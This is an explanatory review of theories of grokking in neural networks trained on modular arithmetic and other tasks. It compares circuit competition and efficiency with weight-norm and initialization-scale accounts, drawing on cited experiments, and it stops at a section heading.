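# Explanations of grokking that do not need competing circuits

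## Grokking and the circuit-competition explanation

Grokking is delayed generalization in a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network first learns to answer every example in its training data, but it does poorly on unseen examples for a long time, sometimes for a thousand times as many training steps as the fitting took. Then it starts answering the unseen examples correctly too, usually quite abruptly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect in *Grokking*, using small networks that learned arithmetic tables, and took the name from a verb in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. Many people stop training once performance on held-out data stops improving, so they could stop before the network generalizes.

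In the best-known explanation of grokking, a memorizing mechanism and a generalizing mechanism compete inside the network under pressure to keep the parameters small, and the generalizing one comes to dominate late in training. Explanations that don't need this competition attribute the delay to the size of the parameters at the start of training, to a late switch from nearly linear learning to learning that builds new features, to rounding errors in the loss, or to instabilities of the training algorithm.

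### Addition modulo 113

Much of the work uses addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The experimenter picks some at random for training and keeps the rest for testing. Power and colleagues worked modulo 97 and also used other operations, such as composing permutations. The modulus 113 comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830. It soon reached 100% accuracy on those, while its test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%.

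The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about order or size. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, since some cells of a table are filled in and the network has to work out the others.

For each pair the network produces 113 logits, one raw score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores $z_c$ into probabilities,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}},$$

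and the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p$ for the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. Suppose the correct logit leads all 112 others by the same margin $m$. The loss is then $\ln(1 + 112e^{-m})$, which comes to 3.74 for a margin of 1, to 0.005 for a margin of 10 and to about 0.0000002 for a margin of 20. Accuracy is 100% in all three cases, since accuracy only registers which logit is largest.

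Cross-entropy loss can keep falling after a network gets every answer right, because multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 lowers the loss. Nanda and colleagues therefore object to the common summary that a grokking network generalizes after reaching zero loss, since cross-entropy never reaches zero in exact arithmetic. Squared-error loss, by contrast, averages the squared differences between the network's outputs and fixed targets (1 for the correct answer, 0 for the others). It is zero when the network hits the targets exactly, and larger outputs would then raise it.

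Training proceeds by gradient descent. At each step the algorithm computes how the loss changes with each parameter and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Adam and AdamW, the optimizers in many grokking experiments, also rescale each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The weight norm is the overall size of the parameters, the square root of the sum of their squares, and weight decay is a constant pull of all parameters toward zero. One can write it as an extra term in the loss:

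$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\alpha$ for the strength of the decay. Once a network has fitted its data, the first term favors larger parameters, because these give larger logits, and the second favors smaller ones. Training settles where the two balance.

### Delay in accuracy and delay in loss

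Researchers usually measure grokking by counting the steps between when training accuracy first reaches a threshold and when test accuracy does. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses a threshold of 99% for both. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses 99% for training and 98% for test, and records a delay of zero if the network reaches the test threshold no later than the training threshold.

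Loss and accuracy can change differently in the same run. In the best-known run of Power and colleagues, accuracy on the held-out pairs barely changed for about 100,000 steps. The loss on those pairs rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall. The flat accuracy curve hid the growing loss on the network's wrong answers. In other cases, accuracy exaggerates the change. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cautions that the striking jump often owes much to the choice of metric and looks less remarkable in plots of the loss. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, study the loss because training optimizes loss, not accuracy. They also point out that the choice of metric can make an accuracy curve misleading in regression, where someone has to decide how close a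 prediction must be to count as correct.

A theory that explains a late fall in test loss therefore may not explain a late jump in accuracy. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also treats high training accuracy, the learning of a useful feature, and high test accuracy as distinct events. Two networks may produce the same training and test curves for different reasons, so a convincing plot may not be enough to choose between rival explanations.

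### What an explanation has to cover

The first thing to explain is how long generalization is delayed. Power and colleagues trained a transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do equally well on the other half.

The delay also ends, at least when the table follows a rule that the network can find, but not always within the training budget. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the same team saw no generalization even when training on 95% of the table. Gromov (2023) points out in *Grokking modular arithmetic* that most possible tables contain only random entries, so they have no rule for a network to learn.

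Dataset size strongly affects whether grokking occurs and how long generalization takes. Power and colleagues trained networks on the table for permutations of five objects. With 25–30% of the entries in training, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training data barely changed and tended to shrink. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on addition modulo 113 did not generalize within 40,000 epochs with 10% or 20% of the pairs, grokked with 30–50%, and generalized at once with 60% or more. A good explanation of grokking should therefore account for both the failure to generalize on smaller datasets and the lack of delay on larger ones.

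Weight decay shortens the wait. It was the most effective of the interventions that Power and colleagues tried, and more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most of the others. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) reports that stronger decay brings the transition forward, up to a point where it prevents the network from fitting even its training data. Nanda and colleagues likewise found slower grokking under weaker decay. (The epoch counts printed next to that statement run the other way, apparently because two of them changed places.)

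Grokking also occurs without weight decay, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with the circuit-competition explanation. Power and colleagues switched the decay off in the million-step run on division to show how late generalization can begin. Gromov obtained grokking in a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, squared-error loss and no regularization, the general name for methods like weight decay that limit how freely a network fits its data. Kumar and colleagues found cases in which the weight norm rises while the network groks. Not all experiments agree. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases*, a network without decay eventually generalizes perfectly, but its test accuracy climbs without a sharp transition. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization, and their measure of the generalizing mechanism showed no sign that it was forming. In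 their networks, dropout (randomly silencing units during training) could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the parameters could not. Their standard run lasted 40,000 epochs, far fewer steps than the million of the division run, so part of the disagreement may be due to how long each team trained its networks.

### The theory of circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, gave the competition account its most exact form. By a circuit they mean an internal mechanism that maps inputs to logits. A memorizing circuit is right on the training examples only, a generalizing circuit on unseen examples too. The efficiency of a circuit is the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. Their claim is that a network groks when three conditions hold:

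1. A generalizing circuit exists alongside a memorizing one, and both do well on the training data.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit is learned more slowly.

Under these conditions, training has two stages. In the first, the memorizing circuit forms quickly and brings training accuracy to 100%. The loss can still fall, for the reason given above, and weight decay penalizes the parameter norm needed to produce the logits. In the second, the generalizing circuit slowly forms and can produce the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. Gradient descent strengthens it while the memorizing circuit shrinks, and test performance improves.

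For addition modulo 113, the first condition is well supported, since Nanda and colleagues had already found a generalizing circuit and worked out its algorithm. The circuit represents each number as an angle, adds the angles, and gives every candidate answer $c$ a logit made up of terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for a few frequencies $w_k$. These cosines all peak together only at the correct answer. The algorithm does not depend on which pairs were in the training set.

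Varma and colleagues built a minimal simulation to show that the three conditions suffice. Two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits. Table G gives a logit of 1 to the correct answer on every pair. Table M does the same on training pairs but gives a logit of 1 to a wrong answer on test pairs. The output is a weighted sum, $w_G G + w_M M$, and training adjusts only the weights. Because the tables are identical on training pairs, the fit to the training data depends only on $w_G + w_M$.

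The simulation controls how fast each table learns by writing its weight as a product of two factors, $w_G = w_{G1}w_{G2}$ and likewise for M, and applying gradient descent to the factors. The gradient for one factor is proportional to the other factor, so a small factor slows growth. The first factors start at 0. The second starts at 1 for table M and at 0.005 for table G, which makes the initial gradient for G 200 times smaller. G is more efficient because it requires a norm of 1, compared with 2 for M.

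The simulation groks when run this way. Table M takes over at once, and the training loss drops. Table G becomes noticeable only around step 2,500. It then replaces M, and the test loss and total norm fall together.

The team then removed one condition at a time. When they raised the norm G required from 1 to 4, more than M required, the test loss stayed high throughout. When they made the starting factors equal, G was at least as strong as M from the beginning, and the test loss fell together with the training loss. The network therefore generalizes because G is more efficient than M, and the delay comes from the difference in their speeds.

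Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the result is limited. The tables are hard-coded, whereas a real network has to build its circuits out of shared parameters, and the differences in efficiency and speed were chosen by hand. They showed that the three conditions are enough to produce the curves, but not whether a given transformer meets them.

### How weight decay divides a logit

The theory's key claim is that weight decay shifts strength toward the circuit that produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. How complete this shift is depends on how the norm scales with the logits. In a simple network of $\kappa$ layers (with rectified-linear units and no bias terms), multiplying all parameters by $c$ multiplies the outputs by $c^\kappa$, so scaling a circuit's logits by a weight $w$ requires scaling its norm by $w^{1/\kappa}$. If the circuit has norm $P$ at $w = 1$, it contributes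 $(w^{1/\kappa}P)^2$ to the squared norm.

Take the costs from the simulation, 1 for the generalizing circuit and 2 for the memorizing one, and suppose that together they must supply a logit of 10 on the training data. Leaving aside the constant in front, weight decay minimizes

$$w_G^{2/\kappa} + 4\,w_M^{2/\kappa} \quad\text{with}\quad w_G + w_M = 10.$$

For $\kappa = 1$ the expression is $w_G^2 + 4w_M^2$. It equals 100 if the generalizing circuit carries the whole load and 400 if the memorizing circuit does. Its minimum is 64 + 16 = 80, with 8 on the generalizing circuit and 2 on the memorizing circuit. Because the weights are squared, moving a small load to the memorizing circuit reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. For $\kappa = 2$ the expression becomes $w_G + 4w_M$. Each unit on the memorizing circuit then adds four times as much as a unit on the generalizing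 circuit, however small the load, so the minimum puts no load on the memorizing circuit.

| Depth exponent κ | Generalizing circuit | Memorizing circuit | Cost of this split | Cost with all 10 on the generalizing circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 80 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 8.89 | 1.11 | 42.9 | 46.4 |
| 1.5 | 9.85 | 0.15 | 21.4 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

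These values agree with Theorem D.4 of Varma and colleagues, which covers any number of circuits that produce identical logits on the training data. Under ordinary weight decay, if $\kappa \geq 2$, only the circuit with the smallest $P$ gets any weight. If $\kappa < 2$, every circuit gets weight in proportion to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$. Two circuits with $P$ equal to 1 and 2 therefore have weights in a ratio of 4 to 1 at $\kappa = 1$ and 8 to 1 at $\kappa = 1.2$, the value used in the simulation.

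A mixture can still have perfect test accuracy. In the 8-to-2 split, a test pair gets a logit of 8 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so the model still picks the right answer. The leftover memorization affects only the loss, which is about 0.039 on test pairs and 0.005 on training pairs.

The strength of the decay, $\alpha$, multiplies both terms of the penalty, so it cancels out in the comparison. Stronger decay lowers the total logit at which training settles and may speed up the shift, but it does not change the proportions. This becomes a testable prediction once dataset size is taken into account.

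The example also exposes a weakness. If $\kappa$ is taken literally as the number of layers, it is at least 2 in any network with a hidden layer, and the theorem then implies that only one circuit contributes to the output. The simulation uses 1.2, which cannot be a number of layers. Varma and colleagues treat the exponent as a modeling device and leave open which of the two cases applies to a real network.

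### Why memorizing grows costlier with data

So far the higher efficiency of the generalizing circuit is an assumption, but Varma and colleagues derive it from the size of the training set. If one network is trained with weight decay on a dataset, and a second is trained the same way on that dataset plus one extra example, the second cannot be more efficient than the first, because it would then have been the better solution for the smaller dataset too. So on average, efficiency can only stay the same or fall as the training set grows.

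A new training example lowers a circuit's efficiency only if the circuit doesn't already get it right. A generalizing circuit gets new examples right, so its efficiency stays the same. A memorizing circuit gets a new pair right only by luck, about one time in 113, and otherwise needs extra norm to store the answer, so its efficiency keeps falling as the dataset grows. With a tiny dataset, say fewer than five examples, memorizing should be more efficient, because a few stored answers take less norm than an algorithm for modular addition. The two kinds of circuit are equally efficient at some larger size, called the critical dataset size. Nanda and colleagues had sketched the same crossing in an appendix in terms of complexity, which grows with the training set for memorization but is constant for the general rule.

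The argument explains why grokking does not occur below the critical dataset size, because weight decay then favors memorization and further training should not help, however long it continues. It explains less about the size above which the delay disappears. In the theory, memorizing more data requires a larger weight norm, but the amount of data needed to eliminate the delay depends on how quickly the network learns each circuit, and the theory assumes those speeds.

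The crossing leads to two new predictions. The first is ungrokking. If a network that has grokked is trained further on a subset of its data smaller than the critical size, memorizing becomes more efficient, so weight should shift back to the memorizing circuit and test accuracy should collapse. This differs from ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which a network usually loses an old skill while learning new material, because the subset contains no new examples. The collapse should set in sharply as the subset shrinks past the critical size. Final test accuracy should be the same under weak and strong weight decay, because $\alpha$ does not affect which circuit is more efficient.

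The second prediction, semi-grokking, is for training close to the critical size, where the circuits are evenly matched. If the network ends up with a mixture of the two, test accuracy should rise late to a middling value. This prediction is weaker because it requires the mixed case of Theorem D.4. It also requires the balance between the circuits to differ from one test pair to another. The lookup tables in the simulation lack this variation, so all test pairs flip from wrong to right at the same moment, when $w_G$ overtakes $w_M$, and accuracy jumps straight from 0 to 100%. Varma and colleagues report both predicted effects in small transformers.

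The claim about $\alpha$ affects how an earlier observation is explained. When Nanda and colleagues reduced the modulus to 53, they saw no generalization at their usual weight decay of 1, but did see grokking at 5. They suggested that such a small table is easy to memorize, so the general rule is favored only under stronger decay. The theory of circuit efficiency rules out this explanation. Under that theory, stronger decay might have made the network generalize sooner, in which case the runs with weaker decay would have generalized eventually.

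### Three things called competition

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks, presents grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit. The word "competition" can refer to at least three claims, some much stronger than others.

The weakest claim in the circuit-competition explanation is succession, meaning that the network has one solution early in training and another late. Nearly everyone who writes about grokking accepts this, including people who reject the explanation's other claims. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, describe succession without competition, where the early solution is what the network can do before it changes its internal features and the late one is what it can do afterwards.

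Coexistence is a stronger claim, that both mechanisms are present in the weights at the same time and their logits add up. The simulation assumes this. Nanda and colleagues found indications of it in their transformer, where the trigonometric circuit formed well before test accuracy rose, while memorized answers still dominated on unseen pairs. But two mechanisms can coexist without affecting each other.

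Displacement is the claim that the memorizing circuit weakens because the generalizing one grows. The theory of circuit efficiency includes this claim and a mechanism for it. The push from the cross-entropy loss weakens as the correct logit's lead grows. While the memorizing circuit works alone, the push is strong enough to maintain it against weight decay. When a second circuit adds to the lead, the push weakens and weight decay shrinks the memorizing circuit. In the simulation, one can test the causal claim by making G so inefficient that it doesn't grow, and M then persists. Testing it in a real network is harder because nobody has worked out how the memorizing circuit operates. Varma and colleagues estimate its strength as whatever remains of the logits after they subtract the trigonometric part.

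The subtitle of *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* uses "competition" even more loosely, to compare the timescales of memorization and generalization, which implies nothing about circuits. A plot of training and test accuracy is evidence for succession at most. An explanation without competing circuits can include succession, and even coexistence, as long as it attributes the delayed improvement to something other than displacement.

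### The dependence on weight decay

One circuit can displace the other only if something penalizes a large parameter norm. Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their theory is that it "relies crucially on weight decay", even though networks grok without it. They consider the explanation incomplete but not wrong. They guess that gradient descent has an implicit bias, a built-in tendency to reach some perfectly fitting solutions rather than others, which also favors the generalizing circuit and adds to the effect of weight decay. Grokking would then be slower with weaker weight decay but would still occur with none. That matches the broad pattern of the experiments, but the team did not test this conjecture. It is also unclear what would have this effect in Gromov's networks, where squared-error loss gives no lasting push toward larger logits.

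The theory also requires a gap between the two kinds of circuit. If there were intermediate circuits, a little more general and a little slower to learn than memorization, the network could pass through them one by one, and test accuracy would rise gradually. Varma and colleagues assume that modular arithmetic has no such intermediates, and they expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that vary widely in learning speed and efficiency.

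The theory attributes the delay to slow learning of the generalizing circuit, which is one of its three conditions, but it does not derive that slowness. Varma and colleagues list its cause as an open puzzle, along with why the delay grows steeply as the dataset shrinks. For networks that start training with very large parameters, they accept that the initial weight norm may slow generalization. For modular arithmetic, they expect some other cause but do not name one.

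## Weight norm and the scale of initialization

A simpler explanation, which needs no second circuit, is that the delay comes from the size of the parameters. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argue in *Omnigrok* that a network groks when its weight norm starts out too large. Such a network fits the training data almost at once but generalizes only after weight decay has reduced the norm to a moderate size.

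### Loss at a fixed weight norm

Liu and colleagues describe a network's parameters by a length, which is the weight norm, and a direction. They train only the direction, holding the norm fixed by rescaling all the parameters after every training step, and record the final training and test loss. Repeating this for many norms gives one curve for training loss and another for test loss.

Plotted against weight norm, the training loss is shaped like an L. It is high below a certain norm, $w_c$, where the network can't fit its data, and stays close to zero above it. The test loss is shaped like a U, with its lowest point near $w_c$. It rises at larger norms because a network with large parameters can fit the training data in many ways that fail on unseen data.

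Liu and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when a network's weight norm starts above $w_c$, where training loss is low but test loss is high. The network quickly moves to a nearby solution that fits the training data. The gradient of the training loss is then almost zero, so only regularization moves the weights any further. Weak weight decay shrinks the norm slowly, and the network generalizes when the norm reaches the band around $w_c$. A network that starts below $w_c$ doesn't need its norm to shrink, so it should generalize without delay.

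They first tested this on a small regression task. A randomly initialized teacher network labeled 100 training inputs and 100 test inputs, and a student with the same architecture learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs. A student that started at half the standard norm generalized quickly with or without weight decay. A student that started at twice the standard norm did not generalize without decay, generalized late with a decay of 0.03, and generalized sooner with a decay of 1. At this larger norm, decay did not affect how long the student took to fit its training data. The task suits the explanation well because the teacher had the standard norm, so a perfect solution had to exist at that norm.

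### Enlarged starts on images, text and molecules

If a large norm causes grokking, enlarging the initial parameters should produce it on ordinary data. Liu and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the initial parameters by a constant, which was 9 in one set of runs. With squared-error loss, the network fitted the 1,000 images quickly, and its test accuracy improved much later. The small training set matters as much as the large initialization, because with more images the range of norms that generalize well widens, and even a network that starts with too large a norm generalizes with little or no delay.

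Grokking was harder to produce with cross-entropy loss. The initial parameters had to be 100 times their usual size. Test accuracy rose to 30–40% early in training, stayed flat for a long time, and then climbed to about 75%. Liu and colleagues still count this as grokking because of the late improvement, though it is much smaller than a jump from chance to 100%.

A network trained on 1,000 IMDb film reviews, with initial weights six times the standard scale and a weight decay of 1, fitted its training data within 100 steps. It began to generalize after about 1,000 steps, less abruptly than on MNIST. A run at the standard scale showed no delay, but it also had no weight decay, so the difference cannot be attributed to initialization scale alone.

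The third dataset, QM9, lists properties of small molecules. With 200 training examples and initial weights three times the standard size, test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000. The standard initialization again produced no grokking. Neither run used weight decay, so weight decay can't have ended the delay. Liu and colleagues infer that some implicit regularization was at work, and they may be right.

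### Why arithmetic networks grok from an ordinary start

Networks grok on modular arithmetic even when their initial parameters are not enlarged. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents the numbers internally. If the representation is random, the later layers have to classify on the order of $p^2$ unrelated cases, where $p$ is the modulus, compared with only on the order of $p$ if the representation places the numbers in a useful order. The random representation therefore requires a larger weight norm to fit the data, and that norm is too large for the ordered one.

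They trained the transformer of Nanda and colleagues on addition modulo 113 and tracked its weight norm. The norm rose while the network fitted the training pairs, peaked while it was overfitting, and fell below its initial value as the network generalized. When they instead held the norm at 0.8 times its initial value throughout training, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

The constrained-norm experiment is the best evidence in *Omnigrok*, because it changes the norm directly in the setting where grokking was first seen. But the constraint was in place from the first step, so the network may never have formed the same early solution as an unconstrained network. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the norm's effect on memorization from its effect on the long delay between memorization and generalization.

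The theory is also less simple when applied to arithmetic. The norm is too large only relative to a representation that the network has yet to learn, so learning that representation becomes part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues accept this, and attribute the dramatic jump in test accuracy on arithmetic tables to its strong dependence on the representation, whereas on MNIST raw pixels are already good enough for decent accuracy.

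### How long weight decay takes

If weight decay is the only force on a network that has fitted its data, the delay is easy to calculate. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and $\alpha$ the strength of the decay. Each step multiplies every parameter by $1 - \eta\alpha$, so after $t$ steps a norm that started at $w_0$ is

$$w_t = w_0(1-\eta\alpha)^t \approx w_0\,e^{-\eta\alpha t}.$$

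Setting $w_t = w_c$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\eta\alpha}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and a starting norm 8 times the target, the wait is $\ln 8 / 0.001$, or about 2,080 steps. Reducing the weight decay to 0.1 makes it ten times as long, about 20,800 steps. The starting norm matters much less because the wait grows only logarithmically with it. Starting at 64 times the target norm instead of 8 times only doubles the wait.

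Liu and colleagues tested how weight decay affects the delay before generalization. For the transformer on addition modulo 113, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude. On MNIST, with the initial weights scaled up ninefold, the relation held only for weight decays between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than this relation predicts.

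The inverse relation supports an important role for weight decay, but it doesn't show that the norm is responsible. Any process that weight decay drives at a rate proportional to the strength of the decay would produce the same relation. Kumar and colleagues point out that their own theory implies it too, since weight decay also changes a network's internal features at a rate proportional to its strength.

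The formula also leaves out the training loss, which under cross-entropy opposes the shrinkage. The norm should therefore fall more slowly than the formula implies and level off where the two balance. If that balance is close to $w_c$, the norm could be nearly constant for most of the delay before generalization.

### The norm-separation delay law

Three preprints from 2026 quantify these ideas. None lists a journal or conference, so their results should be treated as unreviewed.

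Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn the shrinkage argument into upper and lower bounds. They conclude that the delay between fitting and generalizing is, up to constant factors,

$$\frac{1}{\eta\alpha}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}},$$

where $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the squared norm when the network has fitted its data and $V_{\text{post}}$ is the squared norm after it has generalized. With AdamW, they allow the effective rate to exceed $\eta\alpha$. The proof assumes that the training gradient is exactly zero once the network has fitted its data, and that generalizing solutions have smaller norms than memorizing ones. Under these assumptions, a delay requires $V_{\text{mem}}$ to be larger than $V_{\text{post}}$.

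The team ran 293 training runs, most of them with a one-layer transformer on half of the modular addition table. At the standard settings (modulus 97, learning rate 0.001, weight decay 1), the squared norm decayed almost exactly exponentially, at a rate of about 0.0014 per step. Weight decay alone would shrink the norm at a rate of $\eta\alpha = 0.001$ and the squared norm at twice that rate, 0.002. The measured rate is therefore slower than pure decay, as one would expect if the training loss counteracts the decay. The paper describes it as faster because it compares the rate for the squared norm with the 0.001 for the norm itself.

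How well the formula works depends on what the experimenters changed. When they reduced weight decay from 1 to 0.1, the total time to generalize, including the time to fit the training data, grew sixfold rather than tenfold, from 2,100 steps to 12,700. The adjusted delays in the paper imply that the wait after fitting grew about twelvefold, from roughly 990 steps to 12,100. With the measured norms, the formula gives a factor of 8.5.

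The prediction was less accurate when the learning rate changed. Lowering the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should lengthen the delay about tenfold if the norms stay the same. Instead, the total time to generalize rose about 57-fold, from 1,760 steps to about 100,000, and one of the five runs at the lower rate did not generalize within its budget.

Changing the modulus tested the logarithm. Across 49 runs with seven moduli, the measured and predicted delays had a correlation of 0.91, so the norm ratio does track which networks wait longer. It doesn't track how much longer. Going from modulus 127 to modulus 53 raised the average delay from 585 steps to 2,086, a factor of 3.6, while the predicted delay rose only from 1,004 to 1,679. (The predicted values match pure decay of the squared norm at 0.002 per step, although the paper says they use the slower fitted rate.)

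Shrinkage therefore gives a delay of about the right length at the standard settings. The larger errors at other settings suggest that the delay also depends on something the formula leaves out.

### Holding the norm fixed after memorization

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), three of whom were also on the previous team, tested the norm more directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first trained a two-layer network freely on addition modulo 59, with a weight decay of 1, and recorded its norm when test accuracy reached 90%. The norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of pairs in the training set rose from 30% to 65%. With a weight decay of 3, it stayed near 49 over a tenfold range of learning rates.

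The same norm shifted with weight decay, which counts against the threshold that these observations seem to support. It was about 49 at a decay of 3, 55 at a decay of 1 and 63 at a decay of 0.3. If the network had to reach one particular norm before it could generalize, that norm should not depend on the strength of the decay.

The team then let identical copies of the network memorize the training data, and from that point on kept the norm fixed by rescaling all the parameters after every step. They set it to 0.85, 1, 1.15 or 1.3 times the norm at which the unconstrained network had generalized, with 16 random starts for each setting. The table gives the median number of steps until generalization at the lowest and highest learning rates tested.

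| Held norm, relative to the free network | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network generalized at every norm, but it took far longer at larger ones. Up to about $\rho = 1.25$, where $\rho$ is the relative norm, the time grew roughly as $e^{7.5\rho}$, about doubling with each increase of 0.1 in $\rho$. It grew more slowly after that. (At $\rho = 1.3$ and the lower learning rate, a few runs had not finished after 30,000 steps, so the median time is slightly too low.) The exponent was roughly the same for four moduli between 41 and 71.

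This result is causal because the copies differed only in the norm at which the team held them. It also rules out a strict reading of the U-shaped curve, since a norm 30% above the usual one did not prevent generalization. A researcher who stopped after 20,000 steps would have concluded that it did, so part of the right arm of the U may come from runs that ended too soon.

In the run at $\rho = 1$, the norm was clamped right after memorization to the value at which the free network generalized, yet the clamped network took about as long to generalize as the free one. If the delay came from the time the norm takes to fall, as the shrinkage formula assumes, clamping should have removed most of the delay. The delay therefore comes from the time the network takes to change the direction of its parameters, and a larger norm makes that change slower.

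Brief changes to the norm had little effect. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the parameters once and then let them train freely, the norm drifted back, and the time to generalize stayed within about 15% of normal. Starting with a small norm also failed to speed up generalization, because the norm returned to its usual path. These results conflict with the importance *Omnigrok* gives to initialization, at least for arithmetic, but they are consistent with the effect of holding the norm down throughout training.

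Clamping the norm had much less effect in a one-layer transformer with layer normalization. Many transformers use this operation, which rescales internal signals to a standard size, so enlarging the weights before it barely changes the output. In this transformer, the total norm at generalization was not consistent, and holding any single group of weights at a high norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of 2. Without layer normalization, the exponential delay returned and was about twice as steep as in the two-layer network.

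A second task, sparse parity, limited the result further. In this task, the answer depends on a few bits hidden among many irrelevant ones. The network again generalized at a norm that depended on weight decay and hardly at all on the learning rate. But clamping the norm high had the same effect as weakening the decay, so the experiment couldn't separate the two effects. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, sparse parity produced no delay, and the norm grew after the network had fitted its data.

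### A similar norm in five networks

The third preprint, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compares different kinds of networks on addition modulo 97. It measures the norm as a root mean square, the typical size of one parameter, so that networks with different numbers of parameters can be compared. Five networks of width 512 reached 99% test accuracy at an average norm of 0.0219 ± 0.0032. These five included transformers and simpler networks, two activation functions (the nonlinear functions applied inside a network) and several strengths of weight decay. A network of width 256 generalized at a norm of 0.0695.

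The paper treats the agreement as support for a norm threshold that depends on width. But each network was run only once, and the plus-or-minus figure is the spread among the five networks, whose values ranged from 0.0160 to 0.0254. The transformer with the strongest weight decay had the lowest value, which fits the dependence on weight decay in the clamping study.

The timings also make it hard to attribute the delay in generalization to the time the norm took to reach the threshold. In one transformer, trained with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the norm started at 0.126 and was 0.0254 when the network generalized. Weight decay alone would have produced that drop in about 1,600 steps, but the network took 58,000 steps to generalize after fitting its training data. According to the paper, the norms in these runs dropped rapidly to a low plateau, and grokking came near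 the bottom of the drop. The similar norms at grokking may therefore mostly reflect where weight decay and the training loss balance in networks of this width.

A comparison of ReLU and GELU networks supports the same conclusion. The paper reports that both generalized at nearly the same norm, although ReLU took 6.9 times as long, and concludes that the activation function controls how fast the norm falls. But that ratio compares runs with different weight decays. At equal weight decay, the delays were 180,000 steps for ReLU and 54,000 for GELU, a ratio of about 3.3. These two networks started at the same norm and ended at nearly the same norm (0.0219 and 0.0236), so the shrinkage formula gives them almost equal delays. The activation function must therefore have changed something else about training.

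### Grokking while the norm rises

The most direct challenge comes from networks that grok as their weight norm grows. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using squared-error loss, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network fitted the training data first and generalized later, and its norm increased during training.

In the picture of the L and the U, a network that fits its data already has a norm of at least $w_c$, so a further increase should make its test loss worse. Implicit regularization might reconcile this explanation with the molecule data, because it could shrink the parameters in place of weight decay. It can't do so for this network, because the parameters did not shrink.

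The experiment used only 529 pairs, with 90% of them for training, so the test set had about 53 pairs and each one counted for almost two percentage points of accuracy. That is too few to learn much about the exact shape of the jump, but enough to establish late generalization. Kumar and colleagues report the same behavior for other moduli between 13 and 31. They also found that the weight norm rose in a regression task with a quadratic target, again without weight decay.

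Kumar and colleagues' second objection is that a large initial weight norm is not enough to cause grokking. They repeated the MNIST experiment with the same large initial norm but multiplied the network's output by a smaller constant. The delay shrank as they reduced the constant and eventually vanished. The same change removed the delay in the teacher–student task from *Omnigrok*. They argue that a large initial norm matters because it makes early training lazy, and that a large output scale can have the same effect.

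In their review of earlier work, Truong and colleagues report that other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks*, saw grokking on MNIST and IMDb at norms outside the expected range, including cases with no weight decay and a rising norm. He concluded that the norm correlates with grokking but does not cause it.

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced the usual penalty on the norm with penalties that favor sparse parameters (most of them zero) or low-rank ones (weight matrices built from a few simple patterns), and could still produce grokking. The ordinary norm often grew while these networks generalized. They also found that extra depth could induce grokking without any explicit penalty.

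*Grokking Tickets* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) compared a dense network with a sparse network of the same weight norm, which had most of its connections removed. The sparse network generalized faster, so the arrangement of a network's parameters can change the delay before generalization even when the norm is the same.

### Cause, clock or stand-in

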